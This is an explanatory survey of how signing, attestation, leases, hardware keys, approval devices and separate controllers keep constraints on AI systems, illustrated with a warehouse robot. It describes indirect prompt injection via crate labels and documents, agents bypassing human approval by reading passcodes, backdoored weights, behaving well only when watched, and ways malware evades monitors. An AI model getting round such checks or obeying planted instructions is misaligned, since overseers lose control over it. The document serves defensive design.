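Companies including Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) through the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists the weights, configuration, tokenizer and other files by hash, so the publisher does not have to change or repackage the model. The accompanying software, *model-signing 1.1.1*, stores pairs of file paths and hashes. During verification, it checks the signature and then hashes the files again.

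The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends OMS in guidance that its board approved in September 2025 and that was released that November (OASIS Open, *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing*, 2025). The coalition's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) argues for one signature over the whole collection of files, because separate signatures complicate verification and allow the files' versions to become mismatched. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, both genuine, and produce a model that nobody tested.

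The guidance advises developers to sign as early as possible and users to verify as late as possible. If a developer signs only at publication, an insider may have changed the model between training and publication. If the robot verifies only when it downloads the model, someone may change the file on its disk before the next start. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says users can leave verification to the website that distributes a model, but that check cannot detect a later change on the robot.

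The guidance describes three levels of maturity:

- At the basic level, a signature ties the model's files to their creator.
- The next level links a model's signature to those of the models and data from which it came.
- At the most advanced level, signed records describe how the developer made and tested the model, and software can accept or reject it automatically.

OMS mainly provides the basic level, and support for records of a model's origin is planned for later releases. According to the guidance, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

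The Coalition for Secure AI says signing "completely" eliminates the risk that a malicious distributor alters a model. This is true if users verify the signature and know whose signature to expect. But a distributor can still supply an old model with a valid signature, because OMS has no field for a minimum version or an expiry date. The robot's manufacturer could prevent this by listing the OMS file's hash in a SUIT manifest.

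### Hashing a large model

A processor that hashes 2 GB per second needs 8 seconds for the robot's 16 GB model, if the disk can supply data that fast. A 1 TB model takes a little over 8 minutes. An operator who restarts many servers may be tempted to skip the check.

A hash tree makes it possible to check part of a file without reading the rest. The manufacturer divides the 16 GB file into 4,000 blocks of 4 MB and hashes each one. These hashes are the leaves of the tree. The manufacturer then joins them in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains:

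leaf = H(block)
parent = H(left child || right child)

Padded to 4,096 (2¹²) leaves, the tree has 12 levels above them. Of the tree's hashes, the manifest needs to contain only the top one, called the root.

To check a block, the robot hashes it and combines the result with the neighbouring hash at each level. This takes 12 sibling hashes of 32 bytes, or 384 bytes in all. If the final result equals the root in the manifest, the block is genuine. The sibling hashes can be stored on an ordinary disk, because changing one changes the result. At 2 GB per second, hashing a 4 MB block takes about 2 milliseconds.

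Even with the tree, the robot has to hash all 16 GB if it loads the whole model at start-up. However, several processor cores can share the work, and the robot can stop at the first bad block and download only that block again. The benefit is greater for a 1 TB model that eight servers share, because each server hashes only its own 125 GB, which takes about 63 seconds. That model has 250,000 blocks, and checking one block takes 18 sibling hashes, or 576 bytes.

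Checking each block as it is read also protects against changes made between checking and use. If the robot hashes the file on disk and then reads it again to load the model, an attacker may be able to swap the file between the two reads, much as Yee's double-entry disk controller did. The robot should copy each block into memory, hash that copy and load the model from it. Moran and colleagues also require the manifest to stay in protected memory from verification until use. A 32-byte root fits there easily, while a plain list of all 4,000 block hashes would take up 128 kB.

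### What a fixed hash cannot cover

The manufacturer can hash only what exists when it signs the manifest. The robot later receives requests from workers, documents from the warehouse's database and images from its camera, all of which can influence what it does.

In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material that the model reads, and the model follows it. Kurtz and Krawiecka list documents, emails, databases, web pages and memory that persists between sessions as routes for this attack. For example, a label on a crate might tell robots to leave the marked lane. A robot that obeys it still has the approved weights, system prompt and tools, so every hash matches. If the model saves the instruction in its long-term memory, the effect may continue after a restart.

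The manifest can still limit these inputs. It can include the hash of the program that retrieves documents and the public key of the department allowed to issue them, so the robot rejects documents from anyone else. It can also require the robot to erase its memory at each start. These measures don't help if an authorised employee unknowingly signs a document with a hidden instruction, or if the instruction arrives through the camera.

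Some systems also change their weights while in use. If the robot learns from its mistakes, its first update changes the root hash and the next start fails. The manufacturer could keep the original weights fixed and store what the robot learns in a small additional file, but someone would have to test and sign each new version of that file. If the robot signed its own updates, the signature would show only that they came from the robot. The simplest solution is to collect data from the robots, train a new model centrally and issue it as a new release. The Coalition for Secure AI calls for a new signature whenever a developer derives one model from another, even if the only change is quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits.

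### What a valid signature establishes

A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. The Coalition for Secure AI states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on its training and data. If an attacker has poisoned the training data to create a backdoor, the developer signs the backdoor along with the rest of the model. The coalition's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns that such changes can be subtle and hard to detect.

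Even the origin is useful only if the user knows which signer to expect. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers altered a public model to state a falsehood and uploaded it under a name resembling the original developer's. Google (2023) argued that signatures make such attacks detectable, since the altered model will either fail verification or lead back to the attacker. But the attacker can sign with an account created for the purpose. Verification then succeeds for a user who does not notice the different name, and the signature may lead only to an abandoned account. The robot avoids this problem because its secure element accepts only certain keys.

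Developers can also sign statements about a model. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes claims about a model's integrity, about how the developer made it, and about its properties, such as its score on a test. Signing a test score makes the signer accountable for it and prevents anyone from changing it unnoticed, but does not make the score correct. If the claim turns out to be false, the remedy in the coalition's guidance is to trust that signer less in future. The robot's manufacturer might include the hash of a safety test report in the manifest, but the warehouse would still need to judge whether the test conditions resembled its own aisles.

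Government advice also treats signatures as only one of several measures. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance on AI supply chains from New Zealand's NCSC, recommends hashes and digital signatures together with a registry of verified model versions and initial and periodic performance tests, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*.

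### Keeping the signing keys

Moran and colleagues write that a firmware update is "by definition, remote code execution". Anyone who can sign a manifest can therefore run code on every robot that accepts the signature.

Companies often keep signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without revealing the key. This may not be enough if an internet-connected server can request signatures from the module, because an attacker who takes over the server can request them too. For large fleets or critical devices, Moran and colleagues recommend preparing manifests on a protected computer, such as one with no network connection.

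An attacker may also change the software before the manufacturer signs it. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, the attackers inserted their code while the company was building its software, and SolarWinds then signed the result itself, though the Coalition for Secure AI cites the attack as an example of a leaked signing key. Keeping the signing key offline does not prevent this kind of attack. The people who approve a release need to compare the model's hash with the one that the training team signed when training ended.

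The sample manifest requires signatures from three of the manufacturer's five keys, an arrangement called M-of-N signing. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least three leak is then about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. The manufacturer can also still sign when two key holders are unavailable. If each key holder is unavailable 5% of the time, the manufacturer would be unable to sign about 0.1% of the time, compared with 5% if it relied on a single key. These figures are too optimistic if all five people keep their keys in the same office or approve whatever hash the same compromised server displays.

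The warehouse's signature prevents the manufacturer from changing the robot without the warehouse's consent. Moran and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that removes a feature a customer relies on for safety. The owner's signature has a similar purpose in CHIPS Alliance's scheme for firmware updates. Because the manufacturer's signature is also required, the warehouse cannot install a model that the manufacturer has not approved.

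A public log can reveal misuse of a key. Anyone can add a signed release to the log, but nobody can remove one unnoticed. The log uses a hash tree, so a manifest can carry a short proof that the log includes it. For a log with a million entries, the proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The robot can check it offline if it has a signed copy of the log's root. If the robot refuses releases missing from the log, as Apple's devices do with Private Cloud Compute, an attacker with a stolen key has to publish the malicious release where the manufacturer can see it. This helps only if the manufacturer watches the log and outsiders check that the log's operator shows everyone the same version.

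Sigstore, one of the signing systems that OMS supports, combines such a log with short-lived certificates. The developer logs in to an existing account, receives a certificate valid for a few minutes, signs the model and discards the key. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, although an attacker who takes over the account can still sign.

For devices, Moran and colleagues recommend that the manufacturer keep a rarely used root key and use it to authorise working keys, which it replaces from time to time. If a working key leaks, the manufacturer can use the root key to authorise a new one.

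1. It authorises a new working key with the root key and revokes the old one.
2. It signs the current release again with the new key.
3. It searches the public log for releases that it did not make.
4. It reinstalls the software on any robot that accepted one, starting from code that the attacker could not change.

A robot without a connection does not receive the revocation, and an attacker may block the message. The manifest's expiry date does not solve this, because someone with the stolen key can sign a manifest with a later date. The working key's authorisation therefore needs its own expiry date, which only the root key can extend.

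If the root key leaks, the robot cannot distinguish the attacker's updates from the manufacturer's. Some chips store hashes of several root keys and have fuses that permanently disable a compromised key. On a chip with only one fixed root key, the manufacturer cannot fix the problem with an update, because the attacker can sign updates too. The manufacturer may have to replace the hardware.

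## How can a constraint stay in force after the system has started?

A start-up check covers only the software that the robot loads at start-up. Suppose the warehouse robot passes every check at 8:00. At 9:00 an attacker takes over its operating system through a flaw in the camera driver and changes the speed limit in memory from 1.5 to 3 m/s. The robot isn't checked again until it restarts, which may be weeks later. Security engineers call this gap the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem.

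Designers can use hardware to keep a constraint in force on a running system in four main ways. They can grant permission to run as a lease that expires unless someone renews it, have the machine attest to its state repeatedly, keep a key in hardware that will sign only permitted actions, or have a separate controller operate the motors or the network link. Leases and repeated attestation limit how long altered software can control the system. With keys and separate controllers, the altered software may keep running, but some of its actions have no effect.

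### Leases that expire

Many small processors include a watchdog timer, which resets the device unless software restarts the timer every so often. Its usual purpose is recovery from crashes, and malware can restart it as easily as any other program. Huber, Hristozov and colleagues (2020), in *The Lazarus Effect*, turned the timer into a lease that only a server can renew:

1. At start-up, trusted code starts the timer inside a TEE and then hands control to the ordinary software.
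2. The ordinary software asks the trusted code for a fresh random number and sends it to the server.
3. If the server wants the device to continue, it signs a ticket containing that number.
4. The trusted code checks the signature and the number, and extends the deadline.
5. If no valid ticket arrives in time, the device resets. Trusted start-up code runs first and can fetch clean software from the server.

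Malware cannot forge a ticket or reuse an old one, but it could, for example, put the processor into a low-power state in which the timer's clock stops, or wear out the flash memory so that nobody can repair the device remotely. The trusted code therefore also controls the power settings and all writes to flash.

Huber and colleagues built a prototype on a cheap microcontroller running at 96 MHz. Renewing the lease every minute took 0.8% of the processor's time, and renewing it every hour took 0.01%. Restarting with a valid ticket added about 1.4 seconds, and a restart that installed a small update took less than 16 seconds.

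The length of the lease determines how quickly the server can stop a device. Suppose the robot has ten-minute leases and renews them every minute. When the server stops issuing tickets, the robot should stop within ten minutes. In the design above, malware could roughly double that time by holding the last ticket until just before the deadline, because the new lease begins when the device submits the ticket. The trusted code could prevent this by rejecting tickets for random numbers it generated more than a few seconds earlier.

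A lease helps only if someone decides not to renew it. Huber and colleagues leave intrusion detection to other systems, so if nobody notices the attacker for a month, the server keeps renewing the lease for a month. A reset also doesn't remove the flaw that let the attacker in, so the attacker may return the same way until the manufacturer fixes it. But the server can refuse to renew the lease for any reason, so it can stop a robot whose software matches the manifest but whose approved model has started to behave badly.

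### Repeated attestation

The server could require a fresh attestation before each renewal. An ordinary TPM report would not be enough, because the TPM would sign the same start-up values at 10:00 as at 8:00. Code that the attacker cannot alter has to measure the running software again.

Even then, malware can hide between measurements. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of sensors that measure a city's energy consumption. An attacker changes a sensor's program so that it reports false readings, then restores the original just before the daily check. The attacker doesn't need to know the schedule, because the malware can detect the attestation request when it arrives over the network and erase itself. More frequent checks shorten the gap but take time from the device's other work. If the robot hashed its 16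 GB model every minute at 2 GB per second, hashing would take 8 seconds of each minute.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues' solution, RATA, adds a small circuit that records when the program memory last changed. Ordinary software cannot edit this record, which is included in the attestation. If the sensor's program matches the expected hash but last changed yesterday, and the manufacturer's last update was in March, the server can detect that someone has interfered. One version of RATA needs a secure clock, while the other instead requires the device to authenticate the server's requests. Both also make attestation faster, because the device usually doesn't have to hash its whole memory. They formally verified both implementations.

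RATA detects changes after they happen but does not prevent them. It also doesn't detect attacks that misuse the existing program without rewriting it, for example by corrupting its data. RATA is designed for devices that have about 64 KB of memory and run programs only from a fixed region. The robot's operating system writes to memory constantly, so a record of the last write would reveal little about most of that memory. But the model's weights should not change after loading, so a similar circuit might be useful for monitoring the memory that holds them.

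Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, applies repeated checks to the rules that an AI agent must follow. The main example is a hospital system that recommends drug doses. The rules form a grammar that defines every sequence of tokens (pieces of text) the model may produce as an action. The model runs on a GPU, while the grammar is inside a TEE on the CPU. Before the system picks each token, the TEE sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. If a regulator halves the maximum dose of the cancer drug vincristine from 1.5 to 0.75 mg/m², the new grammar prevents the model from writing a higher dose.

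A remote attestation takes at least 200 milliseconds, which is too slow to repeat for every token. The TEE therefore validates a hash of the current policy once every 60 seconds and relies on the result until the next check. A new rule that arrives just after a check may have to wait for almost the whole period. Sharma assumes 5,000 copies of the agent, each making 100 recommendations an hour, and counts the longest wait as 59 seconds:

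5,000 × 100 = 500,000 actions per hour
500,000 ÷ 3,600 × 59 ≈ 8,194 actions under the old policy

That is one or two recommendations per copy. At the 0.03% violation rate that Sharma uses elsewhere as an illustration, two or three recommendations in total would break the new rule. Under a 14-day manual review, the same agents would take 168 million actions before the rule took effect. But the bound grows with the speed of the system. A single robot that sends 100 motor commands a second would send 5,900 in 59 seconds.

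For urgent changes, an emergency signal forces an immediate check and cuts the wait to less than a second. An attacker could keep the system busy with attestations by sending false signals, so Sharma requires a signature on each signal and limits signals to one every 30 seconds.

EHV's stated latency of under 1 millisecond is a design target, and Sharma leaves benchmarks on production hardware to future work. The evidence so far comes from checking a small abstract model. Software explored 324 distinct states with three possible actions and found no way for a forbidden action to get through. The model has only one agent and leaves out conflicting policy updates. Sharma acknowledges that the grammar checks only the form of an action, a limit of formal rules in general. For example, a permitted dose may harm a patient who takes another drug, and the system would still record it as compliant.

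An attacker who controls the host computer could ignore the TEE's output and write a forbidden action directly. EHV therefore ties the credentials for taking actions to the measured code in the TEE, so the host cannot use them by itself.

### Keys that sign only permitted actions

If the warehouse's loading-bay door opens only on a signed command, and the signing key never leaves the robot's secure element, malware cannot copy the key and open the door from elsewhere. But malware can still send the secure element a command to sign, and so can the robot's own model if it follows a hidden instruction on a crate to open the door. Security engineers call this a confused-deputy problem, because a component with legitimate authority uses that authority on behalf of someone who has none.

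Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, address this problem for agents that sign software changes and documents. The operator first registers a manifest. Unlike a start-up manifest, it lists the tools an agent may call and the types of argument it may supply. If the operator already knows which document the agent should sign, the operator also registers its SHA-256 hash before the agent reads anything from outside. Each request then goes through these checks:

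1. A checking program rejects the request if the manifest does not allow it or if the agent has used up its quota of signatures.
2. If the operator has registered a hash, the program compares it with the hash of the document and rejects any mismatch.
3. A second language model judges whether the request fits the user's original instruction.
4. If there is no registered hash, or if the agent has fetched a web page during the session, a person must approve the request. Without an answer in time, the request fails.
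5. The hardware key signs.

If a programmer has reviewed an exact change and asks the agent only to submit it, the programmer can register the change's hash in advance. But if the programmer asks the agent to find and fix a bug, the change does not exist yet, so there is no registered hash to compare and every such request goes to a person.

Sambrook and Sovio tested three models by hiding instructions in documents the models read. Without the checks, the attacks succeeded in 18.1% of 144 trials. With the checks and a registered hash, none succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. In a separate test with legitimate tasks, the checks blocked none of the models' 10 attempts.

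The language model judge was much less reliable. It caught a substitute document with an unrelated name, but when the researchers named the substitute "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", it blocked none of 60 attempts. The protection therefore comes from the hash or, if there is none, from the person. The experiments provide little evidence of how well people do this job, because an unanswered request counted as a blocked attack and the test software approved legitimate requests automatically.

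With a real TPM, a signature took about 0.35 seconds, or 1.4 seconds with the judge. When 20 agents shared the TPM, 67 of 100 requests failed because their sessions expired while they waited.

The hardware in this design protects the key, but the checks are ordinary software on the host. The TPM signs whatever the checking program sends it. Sambrook and Sovio exclude a compromised operating system from the attacks they consider. An attacker who controlled the operating system could skip the checks and use the key, though not copy it. Running the checking program in a TEE, with the key sealed to it, would give better protection.

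### Which site is the agent logging in to?

To log in to websites and online services, many agents use passwords or access tokens stored in files, which any program on the same computer may be able to read. In 2025, malicious versions of the software package Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes giving agents something like passkeys, the hardware-held keys that people can use instead of passwords. A passkey works for only one website, and the browser identifies the website, so someone fooled by a fake bank page cannot use it to log the attacker in to the real bank.

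In Ganesan's design, the program that launches the agent and manages its network connections, called the runtime, does the browser's job. It takes the site's name from the live encrypted connection, and a separate program, the authenticator, signs a login for that name. The model does not supply the name because it reads text from strangers, and a malicious web page might persuade it to request a login for the company's code repository and send the result to the attacker. When the runtime supplies the name, the request carries the name of the attacker's site, for which the agent has no key.

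An attacker can still trick the model into misusing a site it is allowed to visit. To limit the damage, a person signs a mandate with their own passkey. The mandate lists the permitted sites and actions, names the actions that need approval each time, and has an expiry date, so it also works as a lease. If the agent's machine fails a later attestation, the authenticator revokes the credential.

Each login also includes an assurance level, which indicates how well the hardware protects the key:

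| Level | Where the key is | What protects the agent's software |
|---|---|---|
| AL3 | In a TEE | The TEE isolates the agent's code and measures the runtime |
| AL2 | In dedicated secure hardware, such as a TPM | Only the ordinary operating system |
| AL1 | In the operating system's key store, or with a cloud provider's identity service | Only the ordinary operating system or the cloud provider |
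| AL0 | In ordinary software | Nothing beyond that software |

A service can set rules by level, for example by accepting new software packages only at AL2 or above and with a person's approval. The levels describe how well a machine protects the key and, at AL3, the code around the model, but not how well the model behaves.

Ganesan has not built the system, reports no measurements, and gives only an informal security analysis. One weakness is that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program requested a signature. A laptop at AL2 prevents malware from copying the key, but only ordinary software stops malware from using it, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat that software.

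### Human approval through a phone

Both designs send difficult cases to a person, so the agent must not be able to fake the person's answer. Many services email a passcode to the user and treat its return as approval. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues showed that hidden instructions can lead agents built on several recent models to bypass such approval steps, for instance by reading the passcode in the user's inbox.

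In *I-HITL* ("inalienable human-in-the-loop"), Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) prove that no protocol can stop an agent from forging a person's approval if everything the person sends to the service passes through a computer that the agent controls. The proof assumes that the person starts with no secret, so the agent sees everything the person sees. It can work out what the person would send to approve a request, and send that itself. The person therefore needs a trusted device outside the agent's control, with protected links to both the person and the service, so that the agent can neither forge an approval nor enrol a key of its own.

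Many familiar devices cannot show a person what they are approving. A security key with a button but no screen can prove that someone pressed the button, but the person has to rely on the agent's computer to see what the key is signing, and the agent can display one request and submit another.

Countersign, the researchers' prototype, uses a phone. Suppose the robot's model asks to drive at 2 m/s in an empty aisle, and the warehouse's server requires the manager's approval. On an Android phone, this works as follows:

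1. At enrolment, the phone's secure hardware generates a key that cannot leave it and that needs a fingerprint or face scan for every use. A certificate that leads back to Google confirms these properties to the server.
2. The server sends the request, and the app displays it while preventing other apps from drawing over the screen.
3. The manager reads the request and scans a fingerprint.
4. The secure hardware signs the exact text that the app displayed.
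5. The server checks the signature, together with a fresh report from Google that the app and the phone's system are unmodified.

Because the key cannot leave the phone, a busy manager cannot hand it to the agent and let the agent approve its own requests.

The core of Countersign is about 1,000 lines of code on the server and 150 in each app. Breckenridge and colleagues tested it end to end on a Pixel 7, an iPhone 16 Pro Max and a Ledger Flex, a device for holding cryptocurrency keys. The phone's secure hardware detects a matching fingerprint but cannot verify what was on the screen, so the phone versions also depend on an intact operating system. An iPhone gives the server no proof that its operating system is intact. An Android phone does, but its report describes the system as it was when the phone last started, so an attacker who breaks in afterwards may go unnoticed. The Ledger avoids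 most of this problem because its secure element runs the app and controls the touchscreen.

None of this ensures that the manager reads the request. Breckenridge and colleagues leave that question out of their analysis. Sambrook and Sovio warn that people who receive too many requests may start to approve them without looking, as does Ganesan.

### A separate controller for the motors

A signature constrains only equipment that checks signatures. Motors, cameras and radios usually respond to whatever signals reach them, so constraining them requires a component in the signal path that enforces the limit. The robot already has such a component, a motor controller with its own firmware. If the controller stores the speed limit and caps every command at 1.5 m/s, the attacker who changed the limit in the main processor's memory can send a command for 3 m/s, but the wheels will still turn at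 1.5 m/s.

A separate motor controller can enforce a speed limit after the system has started, but only if the main processor has no other connection to the motors and cannot rewrite the controller's firmware or stored limit. The controller should itself verify the signature on any new limit before accepting it. It needs no information about the model, so the limit holds whether an excessive speed command comes from an attacker or the approved model.

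A separate controller can run on the same chip as the system it constrains. SeCloak (Lentz, Sen and colleagues, 2018) keeps a mobile device's cameras, microphones and radios switched off even if an attacker controls Android and the Linux kernel beneath it. It uses Arm's TrustZone to run a second, much smaller kernel on the same processor. When Linux tries to use a protected device, the hardware blocks the access and passes control to the small kernel, which decides whether to allow the access. The small kernel has to examine individual accesses because the hardware's own settings are coarse. On the prototype board, one setting covered 64 pins, and blocking them all to disable the touchscreen would have disabled other parts too.

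The small kernel has about 15,000 lines of code, compared with roughly 13 million for Linux, so far less code has to be trusted. Users choose settings in an ordinary app, which malware might alter. The kernel therefore takes over the screen, displays the settings again and turns on a light that Android cannot control. The user then confirms the settings with a physical button.

Lentz and colleagues assume that the device starts securely and that its list of hardware is complete, since the small kernel cannot block a radio missing from that list. SeCloak is simple partly because it only switches devices on or off. A controller for the robot's network link could similarly allow connections to the warehouse's server and block all others. Deciding whether a message to that server is harmful would take much more code, and perhaps another AI model.

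### The price of failing closed

Any design that depends on a remote answer needs a rule for what to do when no answer arrives. If the robot carries on without a renewed lease, malware can block the connection and keep running. But a rule that stops the robot lets anyone who can block the connection stop it, perhaps with a cheap radio jammer nearby.

EHV blocks every action by the agent when more than 60 seconds have passed since the last successful attestation. Sharma acknowledges that an attacker could halt all agents in an area by jamming the network or misdirecting their requests to the attestation server. An outage of a few seconds could interrupt them if it coincided with a check. Sharma recommends several attestation servers in different places, but accepts the remaining risk because a stopped agent cannot act under an outdated rule. This choice is reasonable for an agent that recommends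 drug doses to doctors who can work without it, but less convincing for a system that monitors patients or balances a power grid, where stopping can itself cause harm.

Longer leases make outages less disruptive but give malware more time to act. With ten-minute leases renewed every minute, the robot can keep running for at least nine minutes without a connection. Huber and colleagues assume that network operators will eventually clear any blockage, and cite earlier work showing that denial-of-service attacks typically last less than 48 hours. A three-day lease would outlast most such attacks, but it would also let a compromised robot keep driving for up to three days after the server stopped renewing its lease.

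Huber and colleagues also suggest a safe mode with minimal functions for when the server is out of reach. The robot might finish setting down its load, drive to the wall at walking pace and park. The motor controller would have to enforce the speed limit, because malware on the main processor could ignore it. A server inside the warehouse would remove the need for an internet connection, but someone would have to protect it.

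An attacker may be able to stop the machines without cutting the connection, by using malware to flood the TPM with requests. In Sambrook and Sovio's test with 20 agents, even ordinary requests overloaded the TPM, and most of them failed. Whoever issues the leases can also stop the machines, which matters even more in proposals to license AI chips.

Blocking only some messages can be worse than blocking them all. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that an agent that controls the computer can block selected approvals, which may cause harm even if a person approved every action that went through. If the robot needed a signed approval both to start a conveyor belt and to stop it, malware could deliver the first and block the second. The stop button should therefore cut the power directly, without needing a signature or a network connection.

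## Which rules can a small trusted component check?

The motor controller can enforce the 1.5 m/s limit because it receives every speed command and only has to compare two numbers. The warehouse's operators also want to enforce rules such as "do not harm anyone", which give the controller no number to compare. Computer scientists have worked out which kinds of rule a simple checker can enforce, depending on what it can observe and how it can respond.

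### Monitors that can only stop a run

A reference monitor is a component that every action must pass through and that allows or refuses each one by fixed rules. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) proved that a monitor that watches one run of a system step by step, and can only halt it, can enforce only safety properties. A safety property, in this technical sense, is a rule whose violation always shows at a definite point in the run.

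Write a run as a sequence of steps σ, which may be endless, and write σ[..i] for its first i steps. A rule is a safety property if, for every run σ that breaks it:

there is a step i such that σ[..i] followed by any continuation also breaks the rule

A monitor can enforce a rule if every violation happens at a specific step and nothing the system does afterward can repair it. Halting at that step never stops a run that could still have complied. "Never drive faster than 1.5 m/s" is such a rule. A monitor cannot enforce "Every crate eventually reaches its shelf" this way, because a robot that has delivered nothing so far might still deliver everything tomorrow, so there is never a step at which halting is justified.

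Other rules cannot be checked because they depend on several possible runs, and the monitor observes only one. For example, a rule might forbid the robot's route from revealing which customer's order it is carrying. Whether a route reveals this depends on the routes the robot would have taken for other customers.

Schneider's own example of an enforceable rule is that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states:

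| Current state | Next step | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| No file read | Read a file | Allows it and moves to "file read" |
| No file read | Anything else | Allows it |
| File read | Send a message | Halts the program |
| File read | Anything else | Allows it |

This monitor needs only one bit of memory, so the smallest secure element could run it. The difficulty is finding every action that counts as a "send". Schneider notes that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them deeply buried. For example, the robot might leak a customer's address by printing it on a label. The monitor must also receive every relevant step, and the program must not be able to alter the monitor.

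Some safety properties cannot be enforced even then. "Every crate reaches its shelf within ten minutes" is a safety property, because a violation can be detected as soon as the ten minutes are up. But halting the robot cannot prevent the violation, because the time still runs out. Schneider makes the same point about a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed time for a resource.

### Monitors that can also change actions

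A monitor can enforce more rules if it can hold back a program's actions and add its own, rather than only halt the program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors of this kind. Suppose that moving a crate in a stock database takes two entries, one to remove it from the old shelf and one to add it to the new shelf. The database is wrong between the first entry and the second. A monitor that can only halt the program must either forbid the first entry or risk leaving the move half done. The more powerful monitor holds back the first entry, reports success to the program, and releases both entries when the second arrives.

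Ligatti and colleagues proved that this technique can enforce any "renewal property" that an empty run satisfies and that a computer can check on finite runs. In a renewal property, an endless run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid. Renewal properties include every safety property and some rules that require something to happen eventually, such as a rule that any program that acts must eventually record an audit entry.

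A monitor that waits until a robot's actions so far satisfy a rule cannot check the rule that every door the robot opens must eventually close. If the robot always opens the next door before closing the last one, every door does close, but at least one is open at any moment, so the monitor would wait forever.

The technique also works badly for physical actions. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email that needs a reply. The monitor cannot fake sending it, because no reply would come. Similarly, the monitor cannot fake a movement of the robot's arm, because the next camera image sent to the robot's model would show the arm in its old position. Adding actions is more useful. If a load must not stay raised for more than a minute, halting the robot would leave the load in the air, but a monitor with its own connection to the motors could lower it.

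### Sorting the robot's rules

| Rule | What the component needs | Can a small component check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the arm's torque below 40 N·m | The motor current | Yes |
| Call only the tools on the list | Every tool call, with its arguments | Yes |
| Do not run after 31 January 2027 | A clock that an attacker cannot set back | Yes |
| Open the loading-bay door at most 20 times a day | A clock and a counter that survive restarts | Yes |
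| Slow to 0.3 m/s when something is within 2 m | A distance sensor wired to the component | Yes, if the sensor is right |
| Do not harm anyone | Where people are and what each action will do to them | No |
| Do not deceive anyone | What is true, what the model has worked out, and what the listener will conclude | No |

The rule about the loading-bay door needs only a little memory. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which presents a theory of run-time checks for AI agents, allows one counter for each item, and the counters can only go up. Most quotas and rate limits work this way. With unrestricted counters, the theory's questions become undecidable, meaning no program could answer them in every case.

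Engineers can turn part of "do not harm anyone" into numbers. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, which lists how much force and pressure the human body can tolerate. A motor controller can keep a robot arm below such a limit. But if the arm is holding a knife, even a gentle push may injure someone.

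The harm can also depend on facts far from the arm. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, use the example of a robot putting a knife down on a table, which is harmless unless a child is near. A simple program can grade every plan in their benchmark of 12,279 tasks, because the task writer has already stated facts such as whether a child is near the table. In a real room, working that out from camera images takes a large vision model, which then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

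Rules against deception are harder still to check, because the secure element receives only what the robot reports. If the robot reports "the aisle is clear", the secure element cannot determine from those words whether the aisle is clear, or whether a false report was an honest mistake. Some forms of deception show only when someone compares runs, for example if the robot drives carefully only when an inspector is watching. *ActPlane* (2026), a system that enforces rules on AI agents through the operating system, excludes "semantic-only" rules, which have no effect that the operating system can observe.

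### Permitted commands that add up to harm

Suppose a worker tells the robot to clear an aisle, and the robot puts two crates, each 0.8 m wide, in front of a fire exit that is 1.6 m wide. Command a puts a crate on the left half of the exit, and command b puts a crate on the right half. Either crate alone leaves 0.8 m for people to get out, but together they block the exit. Both commands respect the torque limit, the speed limit and the tool list, and the blocked exit hurts no one unless there is a fire.

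*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proves that no fixed list of permitted actions can handle a case where command b is harmless alone but harmful after command a. For example, each command might tell a robot to leave a crate at an exit that two crates would block. A checker without memory can't tell whether a came before b, so it must either allow b, which lets the robot block the exit, or refuse b, which also stops the robot from leaving a single harmless crate there.

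Schneider's two-state monitor solves this problem, since "never put crates on both halves" is a safety property. But someone has to think of the rule before the robot starts work. The component also has to track where the crates are, and it will miss a crate that a worker put down by hand. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar failure in a mobile network, where an AI agent gradually lowers the priority of the emergency services' share. Each change passes its own check, but together they make the network miss its required recovery time.

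Designers can sometimes avoid judging an action's consequences by having a person write down the intended task in a form that a simple program can check. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot that has to take medicine to Nurse Station 101. A printed notice on the way directs all packages to Station 103. The trip to Station 103 is physically safe, so a safety check accepts it. The paper adds a gate that compares each action with a mission the operator has signed and does not let text from the camera change the destination.

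Two language models followed a planted change of mission 109 times in 240 trials, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. Chepuri and Srivastava call these results preliminary and have not yet tested the gate in a robot simulator. The gate will still let the robot deliver the wrong medicine if the operator signs a mission to deliver it.

### Why checking the weights in advance does not fill the gap

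If someone could prove in advance that a system will never break the rules, it would not need a monitor. Schneider mentions this option for ordinary programs, which can come with a proof that a computer checks before running them. Nobody knows how to write such a proof for a trained model and a rule like "do not harm anyone". The manufacturer could instead test the model and search its weights for hidden behaviour, but that search also has limits.

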